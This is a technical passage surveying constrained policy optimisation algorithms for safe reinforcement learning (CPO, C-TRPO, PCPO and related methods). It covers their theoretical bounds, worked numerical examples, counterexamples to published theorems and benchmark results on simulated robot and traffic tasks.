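Here $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence. The update subtracts a similar penalty from the reward surrogate. Staying at $\pi_k$ incurs no penalty and is always an option if $\pi_k$ is feasible, so the true return never falls and every later policy is feasible.

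The reserve is very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\beta$ is about 1,400. Suppose the robot's expected cost is 20 and its limit is 25. An update that leaves the surrogate cost unchanged can use the remaining 5 units as its reserve, which permits a KL divergence of about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than a trust region of 0.01. Once the expected cost reaches the limit, the policy can change only in directions that reduce the surrogate cost fast enough to offset the reserve. The best feasible policy often lies at the limit, so learning would slow down most near that policy.

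The reward penalty can stop learning. For small steps, the expected gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to step length. If the penalty grows faster, the best choice is to leave the policy unchanged.

These figures also assume that the designer knows $\epsilon$, which depends on exact cost advantages in every state, including states the robot has never visited. Costs between 0 and 1 guarantee only that $\epsilon$ is at most 100. With that value, $\beta$ rises to 1.4 million.

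### What the proof assumes

Proposition 2 assumes that the policy solves the trust-region update exactly and that the current cost return, the advantages and the averages over states are known exactly. For simplicity, the proof also assumes finite numbers of states and actions. In the experiments, Achiam and colleagues estimated these quantities from batches of 50,000 or 100,000 time steps and replaced the surrogate cost with a linear approximation. They then used a line search to check the constraints, but only against the same estimates.

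They estimated advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines observed costs with the predictions of a value network $V$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\left[c_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\right]$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one observed cost and relies on the network for the rest. At $\lambda = 1$, it uses all the observed costs, which removes the network's bias but adds noise. For the larger robots, Achiam and colleagues found that $\lambda = 1$ greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps, so they used 0.5 for costs. Proposition 2 does not cover such errors.

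*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) reports that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it, partly because its cost-advantage estimates are noisy. The paper also states that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction with infinitely many samples. This overstates the guarantee, because unlimited data would remove the sampling error but not the surrogate's error.

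### Whether later bounds are tighter

CPO's proof uses exact advantages, but its implementation uses GAE. The CUP algorithm was designed to close that gap. It improves the reward first and then moves the policy back towards the constraint. The first version of *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) claimed a bound tighter than CPO's by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ at $\lambda = 0$, which is a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The ditch example contradicts this claim, because the bound would allow an error of about 0.02 but the actual error is 0.7.

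The later version, *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), has a different bound, which equals CPO's at $\lambda = 0$. For other values of $\lambda$, and for the same $\epsilon$ and average total variation, its error term is CPO's multiplied by

$$(1-\lambda)\left(1 + \gamma\lambda(|S|-1)\right)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the bound is looser than CPO's for any problem with 22 or more states, and about 470 times looser with 10,000. For a robot with continuous states, it gives no finite limit. CUP's bound covers the estimator that people use, but it is not tighter for the problems they apply it to.

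Milosevic and colleagues obtain a smaller excess by changing the trust region. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds to the KL divergence a barrier term that grows as the surrogate cost approaches the limit. The barrier uses up part of $\delta$, and only the remainder enters the bound. The excess is smaller because the policy moves less. For the same KL divergence, the bound equals CPO's. Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's analysis to a constraint that includes the variance of the cost, and their bound keeps the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$.

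*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) instead works directly with the policy's parameters and limits the excess to half the step-size allowance times the largest second derivative of the cost return along the update. This bound has no explicit factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, but the derivative is unknown in advance and may itself be large, so neither bound is tighter in general.

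CPO's bound is useless for constraints on the undiscounted long-run average cost per step, because its error term grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even after rescaling to cost per step. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) shows the same for the reward bound behind TRPO. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) therefore derives a separate bound for average costs, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) adds an algorithm for episodes of fixed length.

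ACPO's bound replaces the discounted horizon, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, in the error term for cost per step with a constant $\sigma^*$, which measures how quickly the robot's position stops depending on where it started. This constant is the largest value, over all policies, of $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda_2}$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between states. When $\lambda_2$ is close to 1, the effects of a change last a long time. Agnihotri and colleagues say their bound is tighter than the earlier average-reward bound, which uses Kemeny's constant, a measure of the expected number of steps to reach a typical state.

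A two-state example shows that ACPO's tighter bound cannot hold as stated. In state X, the first action leads to state Y with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.99. From Y, the robot returns to X with probability 0.01 whatever it does. If the robot always takes the first action in X, it spends half its time in each state. If it instead takes the second action on 2% of its visits to X, its share of time in Y rises to about 0.75, a shift of about 0.25. The average total variation between the two policies is 0.01 and $\sigma^*$ is about 7, so ACPO's bound would cap the shift at about 0.07. The bound with Kemeny's constant caps it at about 0.5, which is correct in this case.

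## Constrained Policy Optimization: solving for reward and constraint together

Solving CPO's update exactly would take too much computation for a neural network, so the program that Achiam and colleagues ran solves a simplified version at each iteration. The full update is TRPO's with one extra condition, the limit on surrogate cost:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_k,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]$$

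$$\text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_k,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

Reward and cost enter the same problem, so CPO picks the most rewarding step among those it estimates to be within the limit.

### One iteration

The robot first runs the current policy to collect a batch of trajectories. For the ant, a batch of 100,000 time steps contains about 200 episodes. From the batch, the algorithm estimates four things:

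- $g$, the gradient of the reward surrogate with respect to the network's parameters
- $b$, the gradient of the cost surrogate
- $H$, the curvature matrix of the KL divergence
- $m = d - J_C(\pi_k)$, the slack, which is negative if the policy is over the limit.

As in TRPO, it then treats the surrogates as straight lines and the KL divergence as a quadratic. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\theta} \; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le m \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta$$

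The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost limit is a flat plane that may cut through it. For the ant, this is a search in about 4,500 dimensions. Its dual is an equivalent problem with only two unknowns, a multiplier $\eta$ for the trust region and a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for the cost:

$$\max_{\eta \ge 0,\, \nu \ge 0} \; -\frac{1}{2\eta}\left(q_{gg} - 2\nu q_{gb} + \nu^2 q_{bb}\right) - \nu m - \eta\delta$$

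Here $q_{gg} = g^\top H^{-1}g$, $q_{gb} = g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $q_{bb} = b^\top H^{-1}b$. The form above matches the trust region that Achiam and colleagues define. They print the last term at half this size, which corresponds to a trust region with half the permitted divergence.

Each further cost constraint adds one unknown. With a single constraint, the dual has a closed-form solution. If the plane cuts the ellipsoid and the limit affects the step,

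$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{q_{gg} - q_{gb}^2/q_{bb}}{2\delta - m^2/q_{bb}}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{q_{gb} - \eta m}{q_{bb}}$$

If this formula makes $\nu$ negative, the best step for reward already meets the limit. The algorithm then sets $\nu$ to zero and takes the TRPO step. In both cases the proposed parameters are

$$\theta^* = \theta_k + \frac{1}{\eta}H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$$

The conjugate gradient method computes $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. TRPO needs only the first, so CPO does roughly twice the computation at this stage. Dot products then give the three $q$ values.

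A line search then shortens the step until both the surrogate cost and the KL divergence of the proposed policy are within their limits.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.02$. The trust region is then a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\delta} = 0.2$. Let the reward gradient be $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the cost gradient $b = (1, 0)$, so only the first parameter affects cost.

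TRPO would move by 0.2 in the direction of $g$, to $(0.12, 0.16)$. If the slack is 0.05, this step would exceed the limit by 0.07. The formulas give $\eta \approx 4.13$ and $\nu \approx 0.39$, and CPO moves to about $(0.05, 0.194)$, where the edge of the circle meets the cost limit. The estimated reward rises by 0.185, compared with 0.2 for the TRPO step.

The multiplier $\nu$ measures how much reward would be gained per unit that the constraint is loosened. At $\nu \approx 0.39$, loosening it by 0.01 would raise the reward by about 0.004. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at every update. The primal-dual method that Achiam and colleagues used for comparison starts from the previous value and adjusts it by a learning rate times the violation. With their learning rate of 0.01 and a policy 2 units over the limit, the multiplier would take about 20 updates to climb from 0 to 0.39.

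Suppose the surrogate cost is curved, so that a step of $(x, y)$ raises it by $x + y^2$ instead of $x$. The proposed step would raise it by 0.0875, which is more than the slack of 0.05. Halving the step to $(0.025, 0.097)$ reduces the rise to 0.034, so the line search can accept the smaller step.

The table shows the proposed step for four amounts of slack, with everything else unchanged.

| Slack | Step | Change in reward | Estimated cost after the step |
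|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | (0.12, 0.16) | +0.200 | 0.03 under the limit |
| 0.05 | (0.05, 0.194) | +0.185 | at the limit |
| −0.1 | (−0.1, 0.173) | +0.079 | at the limit |
| −0.3 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.120 | 0.1 over the limit |

In the third row, the policy starts above the limit, but CPO can still bring it back to the limit in one step while gaining some reward. CPO needs a different rule for the fourth row.

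### When no step is good enough

If the policy is 0.3 over the limit, the first parameter has to fall by at least 0.3, but the trust region allows only 0.2. No step satisfies both conditions. In general this happens when $m$ is negative and $m^2/q_{bb}$ is greater than $2\delta$. CPO then ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region permits:

$$\theta^* = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q_{bb}}}\;H^{-1}b$$

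In the example, the policy moves to $(-0.2, 0)$, which is still 0.1 over the limit. If the gradients stay the same, the next update is the one in the third row, which returns the policy to the limit.

Achiam and colleagues justify this direction by considering what happens as the problem becomes infeasible. As the excess grows towards 0.2, the set of acceptable steps shrinks to the single point $(-0.2, 0)$, so the recovery rule continues smoothly from the ordinary one. Their pseudocode runs the same line search after a recovery step, which is meant to enforce the estimated constraints. But a recovery step usually can't meet the cost limit, so a working program needs a weaker test, such as requiring the cost to fall.

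Recovery lowers the example policy's reward by 0.12. Agnihotri adds the reward gradient to the recovery step to reduce such losses. For example, a step of $(-0.16, 0.12)$ would leave the reward unchanged, but the policy would be 0.14 over the limit, compared with 0.1 after recovery alone. Tangri and Calliess, whose constraint depends on both the mean and the variance of the cost, use two levels of recovery. If the trust region contains a policy with an acceptable mean cost, the update keeps the mean within its limit and minimizes the combined bound on mean and variance. Otherwise it reduces only the mean. PCPO avoids a separate recovery rule by projecting the policy back towards the constraint.

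### A safety margin from cost shaping

CPO aims for the limit exactly, so even a small error can put the policy over it. Achiam and colleagues add a margin by charging the robot for being in danger as well as for harm. They replace the cost $C$ with

$$C^+(s,a,s') = C(s,a,s') + w\,\hat{p}_T(s)$$

where $\hat{p}_T(s)$ is the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next $T$ steps, and $w$ is a weight. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units makes the prediction, and the algorithm retrains it at every iteration. They set $T$ to 5 for the point mass and 20 for the larger robots.

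The added term is never negative, so a policy that keeps its $C^+$ return within the limit also keeps its true cost return within it. The term also lets the algorithm learn before any harm occurs. A robot with a 60% predicted chance of leaving the safe area receives a penalty of 0.6 on that step, even if it turns back in time.

The designer doesn't control the size of the margin directly. If the network fails to predict a danger, there is no margin against it, and if it overestimates danger, the robot becomes too cautious. In one of the ant tasks, the limit was 0.2 over episodes of 500 steps. With a weight of 1, an average prediction of 0.001 per step would have used up almost the entire limit. Achiam and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 for that task and 1 for the others, except for one task where they left out the shaping because the episodes were so short.

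### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks, Circle and Gather. A point mass and a four-legged ant learned both, and a humanoid learned only Circle. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running fast along a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 on every step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the point mass, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip is 5 wide, so the best policy that satisfies the constraint can't follow most of the circle. In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

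| Task | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant, Circle | 10 | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid, Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point, Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 5 |
| Ant, Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 10 |

The results appear only as learning curves averaged over training runs with different random seeds, with no table of final returns or costs. Achiam and colleagues conclude from these curves that CPO brought the cost close to the limit on every task and held it there, "almost exactly" in the two point-mass tasks. TRPO, which ignores cost, exceeded the limit on every task, so the constraints did restrict the robots.

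The curves don't show whether each run satisfied the original constraint. Except in the point-mass Gather task, they plot the shaped cost $C^+$, because that is what the algorithm constrained. They are also averages over seeds, so one run 3 units over the limit and another 3 units under would average to the limit.

The sampling error could also be large compared with the limit. A batch for the ant's Gather task has about 200 episodes, so a policy at the limit of 0.2 bombs per episode would hit about 40 bombs. If these hits are independent, the estimated average has a standard error of about 0.03 bombs per episode, or 16% of the limit.

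The main comparison was with primal-dual training, which used the same trust region, advantage estimates and line search as CPO but learned its multiplier. It usually met the cost limit by the end of training, but not throughout. In the ant's Circle task, the cost stayed near the limit until the ant learned to run at around iteration 350, then rose sharply because the multiplier had been learned while the ant was slower. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass within its limits but substantially reduced its return.

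Fixed penalties did worse than CPO when Achiam and colleagues trained TRPO on the reward minus 1, 5 or 50 times the shaped cost. In the ant's Circle task, a weight of 1 produced policies with very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward. They tried no weights in between, so one may work for this task, but the result shows that the range of workable weights is narrow.

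The last experiment removed cost shaping from the two ant tasks and plotted the true cost. CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping, and shaping removed most of the remaining excess. This result is the paper's best evidence that the approximation errors were small in practice, even though the theoretical bound allowed enormous ones. But the experiment covers only one robot, and the paper again shows the size of the excess only on a graph.

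In the 2021 thesis, Achiam repeats the experiments but is more cautious, limiting the claim that CPO enforces constraints better than primal-dual training to "these experiments" and adding that "the story is complicated and merits further analysis". A broader benchmark later in the thesis shows CPO's limits, so Achiam returns to learned multipliers.

### C-TRPO: building the limit into the trust region

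CPO's cost constraint has no effect until a step would cross it. In the two-parameter example, a slack of 0.15 and a slack of 15 produce the same step. A single update can therefore use up all the slack, after which any error in the wrong direction causes a violation.

Milosevic and colleagues designed C-TRPO to turn the policy away earlier. Their algorithm has no separate cost constraint. It measures the distance between policies with a divergence that also depends on how much of the slack a step would use. If $u$ is the estimated rise in cost and $m$ is the slack, the divergence is

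$$\bar{D}_C(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) = \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) + \beta\left[u - (m-u)\log\frac{m}{m-u}\right]$$

and it is infinite if $u$ is greater than $m$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the barrier. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the update approaches CPO's.

Near the current policy, the barrier changes the curvature matrix from $H$ to

$$H_C = H + \frac{\beta}{m}\,b b^\top$$

This narrows the trust region in the direction that raises cost, and narrows it more as the slack runs out. TRPO's step formula then works unchanged. In the example with $\beta = 1$ and a slack of 0.05, the first entry of the matrix rises from 1 to 21. The proposed step is about $(0.007, 0.197)$, which uses a seventh of the slack, whereas CPO uses all of it. The estimated gain in reward is 0.162, compared with 0.185 for CPO. With a slack of 5, the step is $(0.103, 0.165)$, close to TRPO's.

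The barrier also resists steps that reduce cost, since the quadratic is symmetric. If the policy exceeds the limit, the divergence is undefined and C-TRPO switches to CPO's recovery step. C-TRPO then keeps reducing cost until the policy is well inside the limit, a rule called hysteresis. In the experiments the threshold was 80% of the limit, so once a policy's cost exceeded the limit of 25, it had to fall to 20 before C-TRPO optimized reward again. Without this rule, a policy that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the limit.

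### What C-TRPO guarantees

Milosevic and colleagues prove their strongest results for idealised versions of the algorithm. If the program could compute the divergence from true expected costs, every trust region would contain only feasible policies. If the first policy were feasible, all later ones would then meet the limit on expected cost. But the exact divergence depends on the expected cost of a policy that the robot hasn't run. The practical algorithm uses the surrogate instead, and like CPO, it guarantees a bound on how far the expected cost can exceed the limit.

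Milosevic and colleagues also analyze the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters follow a continuous path. They prove that this path never leaves the feasible set and that its reward converges to that of the best feasible policy. If several feasible policies achieve this reward, the path converges to the one closest to the starting policy under the new divergence.

The second result distinguishes C-TRPO from methods that subtract a fixed barrier penalty from the reward. Such a penalty changes which policy is best and usually keeps the final policy some distance inside the limit. C-TRPO instead puts the barrier in its measure of distance between policies and leaves the objective unchanged, so the barrier slows the approach to the limit without changing which policy is best.

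The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, exact gradients and a parametrisation that can represent every policy. The last condition holds for a table with an entry for each state and action, but not for a small network that outputs Gaussian motor commands.

### How well it works

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated tasks, using five seeds and 10 million time steps per run. Four tasks limit a running robot's speed, and four involve steering a robot around unsafe areas or within a boundary. They measured final cost and cost regret, which is the total amount by which the policies exceeded the cost limit during training. The table shows their results for CPO and C-TRPO with a cost limit of 25.

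| Task | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
| Racecar, circle | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point, goal | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
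| Point, push | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| Car, button | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

On the ant and half-cheetah, C-TRPO cut cost regret by more than 80%, and its returns were within 3% of CPO's on six of the eight tasks. On the last three tasks in the table, however, cost regret hardly changed and the final policies still exceeded the limit. Milosevic and colleagues call C-TRPO safe at the end of training based on an average across all eight tasks, which hides the violations on these three.

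Hysteresis explains only part of C-TRPO's improvement over CPO. When Milosevic and colleagues gave CPO the same recovery rule, its regret also fell, but C-TRPO without the rule still did better than CPO with it.

A separate comparison found a similar split. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, trained the algorithms on nine tasks with the same limit and averaged costs over the last 100 rounds of training. C-TRPO stayed within the limit on all five speed-limit tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with costs of 34.8, 28.9 and 28.3. CPO's costs on those three were slightly lower, at 33.3, 25.0 and 27.4.

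### The error that remains

C-TRPO's trust region contains only policies that are safe according to the surrogate. If the surrogate underestimates the cost, a policy inside the region can still break the limit. The slack $m$ is also an estimate. Suppose a policy's true cost is 24, the limit is 25 and the batch estimate has a standard error of 2. About 31% of batches would then give an estimate above the limit and trigger an unnecessary recovery. A policy with a true cost of 26 would look safe equally often, and the algorithm would then keep optimizing reward instead of reducing cost.

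Milosevic and colleagues tested this weakness by adding random noise to the predicted cost values in the ant task, and cost regret increased with the noise. They also found that returns start to fall when $\beta$ is above 1, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL divergence. They did not analyse how the algorithm behaves with a finite number of samples, so there is no theorem for how large a batch has to be. Noisy estimates may also be why results improved so little on the navigation tasks, though neither comparison tested that explanation.

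In a follow-up paper, Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that C-TRPO scales poorly and needs a lot of data because it relies on TRPO. They replace it with C3PO, which drops the curvature matrix and penalises any update whose estimated rise in cost exceeds 5% of the remaining slack. Unlike C-TRPO's barrier, this penalty is also defined for policies over the limit. In their experiments, C3PO finished within the limit on six of eight tasks, but its final cost was higher than C-TRPO's on the point-mass goal task (37.9 versus 23.3) and the car's button task (53.4 versus 34.0).

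## Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization: improve first, then correct

CPO switches to a recovery rule when no policy in its trust region meets the cost limit. Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) avoids that case by handling reward first and then cost. Yang and colleagues modelled it on projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest permitted point.

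### The two steps

PCPO begins with a TRPO update that ignores cost and stays within the trust region $\delta$. This gives an intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$. PCPO then looks for the closest policy that meets the surrogate cost limit:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; D(\pi, \pi_{k+1/2}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_k,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d$$

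The distance $D$ is either the KL divergence between the policies or the Euclidean ($L^2$) distance between their parameters. Yang and colleagues omit the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ when they state this constraint, although their proof includes it. At $\gamma = 0.995$, a program without it would underestimate every change in cost by a factor of 200.

For a neural network, PCPO uses the same approximations as CPO, with reward gradient $g$, cost gradient $b$, curvature matrix $H$ and slack $m$. The cost limit becomes a flat plane, and the projection moves the parameters straight to it. The whole update has a closed form:

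$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + sH^{-1}g - \max\left(0,\; \frac{s\,b^\top H^{-1}g - m}{b^\top L^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}$$

Here $L$ is $H$ for KL projection and the identity matrix for $L^2$ projection. The numerator is the amount by which the TRPO step would exceed the limit. If it is negative, PCPO leaves the TRPO step unchanged. The update requires no learned multiplier and no line search. With several cost limits, PCPO projects onto each in turn.

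### What the correction gains and loses

In the earlier two-parameter example, $g = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = (1, 0)$ and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2. TRPO moves to $(0.12, 0.16)$. The slack is 0.05, so this step exceeds the limit by 0.07. PCPO then moves the first parameter back by 0.07 and ends at $(0.05, 0.16)$.

| Slack | CPO step | PCPO step | Reward, CPO | Reward, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
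| 0.15 | (0.12, 0.16) | (0.12, 0.16) | +0.200 | +0.200 |
| 0.05 | (0.05, 0.194) | (0.05, 0.16) | +0.185 | +0.158 |
| −0.1 | (−0.1, 0.173) | (−0.1, 0.16) | +0.079 | +0.068 |
| −0.3 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.3, 0.16) | −0.120 | −0.052 |

In the second row, PCPO gains less because the projection removes part of the reward step without replacing it, whereas CPO uses the freed room in the trust region to move further along the second parameter. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, which also projects network parameters, describes this as a main limitation of its method, because the projection generates no new direction for improvement.

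In the last row, the policy starts 0.3 over the limit. CPO uses the whole update to reduce cost and is still 0.1 over, while PCPO reaches the linearised limit in one update and loses less reward. But PCPO's step has length 0.34, which takes it well outside the trust region. In this example, PCPO leaves the trust region whenever the policy starts more than 0.12 over the limit.

That PCPO has no line search also matters if the cost is curved. Suppose a step of $(x, y)$ raises the cost by $x + y^2$, as in the earlier variant of the example. With a slack of 0.05, PCPO's step raises the cost by about 0.076 and puts the policy over the limit. CPO's line search would shorten such a step, but PCPO takes it and corrects the excess at the next update.

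### What the theorems guarantee

If the current policy meets the limit, PCPO with KL projection has the same guarantees as CPO. The policies that meet the surrogate limit form a convex set that includes the current policy, so projecting onto this set keeps the new policy within $\delta$ of the current one. CPO's bounds on lost reward and excess cost then apply.

If the current policy is over the limit by $v$, the projection also has to make up that excess, which can take the new policy out of the trust region. Yang and colleagues show that the KL divergence from the current policy is then at most $\delta + \alpha v^2$, where $\alpha = 1/(2b^\top H^{-1}b)$. Their second theorem puts this sum in place of $\delta$ in the cost bound, where $\epsilon_C$ is the worst-state cost advantage:

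$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2(\delta + \alpha v^2)}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In the last row of the table, $\delta$ is 0.02 and $\alpha v^2$ is 0.045, so the divergence can be at most 0.065, and it is actually 0.058. For the same $\epsilon_C$, the permitted excess is 1.8 times as large as for a policy that starts within the limit. CPO has no comparable bound for its recovery steps.

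The second theorem makes the same substitution in the reward bound, but the resulting bound is wrong. The proof assumes that the estimated reward does not fall, which is certain only if the current policy meets the limit. Consider a task with a single decision and $\gamma = 0$. One action has a reward and a cost of 1, and the other has a reward and a cost of 0. A policy that chooses the costly action half the time has an expected cost of 0.5. If the limit is 0.3, projecting onto the limit lowers the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.3, but the theorem allows no loss of reward when $\gamma = 0$.

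The proofs also treat the KL divergence as symmetric, and the second proof treats it as quadratic. Both approximations are accurate for small updates but less accurate for the large corrections that the second theorem is meant to cover.

### KL or $L^2$ projection

KL projection makes the correction that changes the robot's behaviour least, while $L^2$ projection makes the one that changes the parameters least. The two corrections are the same in the example above because $H$ is the identity matrix. They generally differ in a real network, where some parameters affect behaviour much more than others.

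Suppose $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.25, so the first parameter has four times the effect on the KL divergence. Both parameters raise the cost equally, with $b = (1, 1)$. The policy is at its cost limit and $\delta = 0.02$. The table shows the update for two reward gradients.

| Reward gradient | TRPO step | After KL projection | After $L^2$ projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (−0.08, 0.08), reward +0.08 | (−0.2, 0.2), reward +0.2 |
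| (3, 2) | (0.12, 0.32) | (0.032, −0.032), reward +0.032 | (−0.1, 0.1), reward −0.1 |

In the first row, $L^2$ projection gains more reward, but its divergence of 0.025 is outside the trust region even though the policy started within the limit. In the second row, $L^2$ projection lowers the reward. KL projection never lowers the estimated reward when the current policy meets the limit. The two theorems on worst-case cost and reward cover only KL projection.

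The two versions can also settle on different policies. With KL projection, PCPO stops at the limit when $g$ and $b$ point the same way. This is the usual condition for a constrained optimum, where no small change raises the reward without raising the cost. With $L^2$ projection, it stops when $H^{-1}g$ and $b$ point the same way, which in the example happens at a reward gradient of $(4, 1)$. PCPO would stay there even though increasing the first parameter and reducing the second by the same amount would raise the reward at no extra cost.

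Yang and colleagues relate the choice of projection to the singular values of the Fisher information matrix $H$, which measure how strongly the KL divergence responds to parameter changes in different directions. Let $K$ be an upper bound on the curvature of the expected return. KL projection is guaranteed to improve the return if the smallest singular value is above $Ks/2$ and the current policy meets the limit. When a singular value is very small, PCPO can take a long step in parameter space with little change in divergence, and the linear estimate of reward may be inaccurate over that distance.

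For $L^2$ projection, Yang and colleagues claim an improvement whenever the largest singular value is at most 1 and $s$ is below $2/K$. The second row of the table is a counterexample, with singular values of 1 and 0.25, where the reward falls even if the return is linear ($K = 0$). In their proof, they overlook that contributions from different directions can have opposite signs. They also derive a limit on the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, but they confuse the largest singular value of $H^{-1}$ with the smallest of $H$, which is its reciprocal.

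In their experiments, reward rose more steadily with KL projection, while $L^2$ projection led to lower total costs for the ant and in both traffic tasks. They attribute the higher costs under KL projection to errors in estimating $H$ and in computing $H^{-1}b$. On the traffic-light task, PCPO with KL projection even had higher costs than TRPO, which ignores cost. The largest singular value of $H$ was many times the smallest, and the 10 conjugate gradient iterations were too few for an accurate correction. Using 20 iterations reduced the error and the cost.

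$L^2$ projection lost its advantage under stricter constraints. When Yang and colleagues set the limit to zero and shrank the safe area, $L^2$ projection produced widely varying cost in the point-mass Circle task and poor reward in the point-mass Gather task. KL projection met the constraint and earned the highest reward.

### The 2020 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four tasks. Two were Circle and Gather, which a point mass and an ant each learned. The other two were traffic-control tasks with larger states:

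- In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights from a state of 156 numbers. It earns reward for traffic flow, and no light should stay red for more than 7 seconds in a row.
- In Bottleneck, the agent controls a fleet of autonomous vehicles at a merge from a state of 141 numbers. It also earns reward for traffic flow, and human-driven vehicles should not be slow for more than 10 seconds.

Both traffic tasks had a cost limit of zero. Each algorithm had five training runs per task, with $\delta = 0.0001$ throughout.

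Yang and colleagues report that PCPO averages more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and around 15% more reward than earlier methods. They measure constraint violation as total undiscounted cost, which includes unsafe events that the limit allows. The results vary widely between tasks. At the same reward, PCPO accumulated 66 times less cost than CPO in the point mass's Circle task, 15 times less in its Gather task, and 5.42 times less in Bottleneck. A factor of 66 on one of six combinations of task and agent would alone push a simple average above 10, so the 3.5 figure must have been calculated differently.

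Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with penalty methods, one using a learned multiplier and one a fixed weight, only for the point mass. On the two ant tasks and the two traffic tasks, they compared it only with CPO and TRPO. They conclude that PCPO was the only algorithm to learn constraint-satisfying policies on every task, but they also report some remaining violation in Grid and Bottleneck.

The small trust region probably also favoured PCPO. Achiam and colleagues had used a $\delta$ of 0.01, a hundred times larger. In the two-parameter example, reducing $\delta$ by a factor of 100 shrinks the circle's radius to 0.02, so CPO needs about 15 updates to bring a policy that is 0.3 over the limit back to it. PCPO still needs only one, because $\delta$ does not restrict its projection, but the resulting divergence is about 225 times what $\delta$ permits. A larger $\delta$ would therefore speed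 up CPO's recovery much more than PCPO's.

PCPO still outperformed CPO when Yang and colleagues cut the data for each update to 1% of its usual size, although reward and cost fluctuated more. However, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) judged in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO.

### FOCOPS and CUP: projection without a curvature matrix

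PCPO still needs $H$, and errors in the inverse of $H$ can undo the correction, as the traffic-light task shows. Later algorithms use first-order methods, which need only gradients.

Zhang and colleagues introduced FOCOPS, which solves CPO's problem over all possible policies before returning to the network. If the current policy is feasible, the best update has the form

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\kappa}\right)$$

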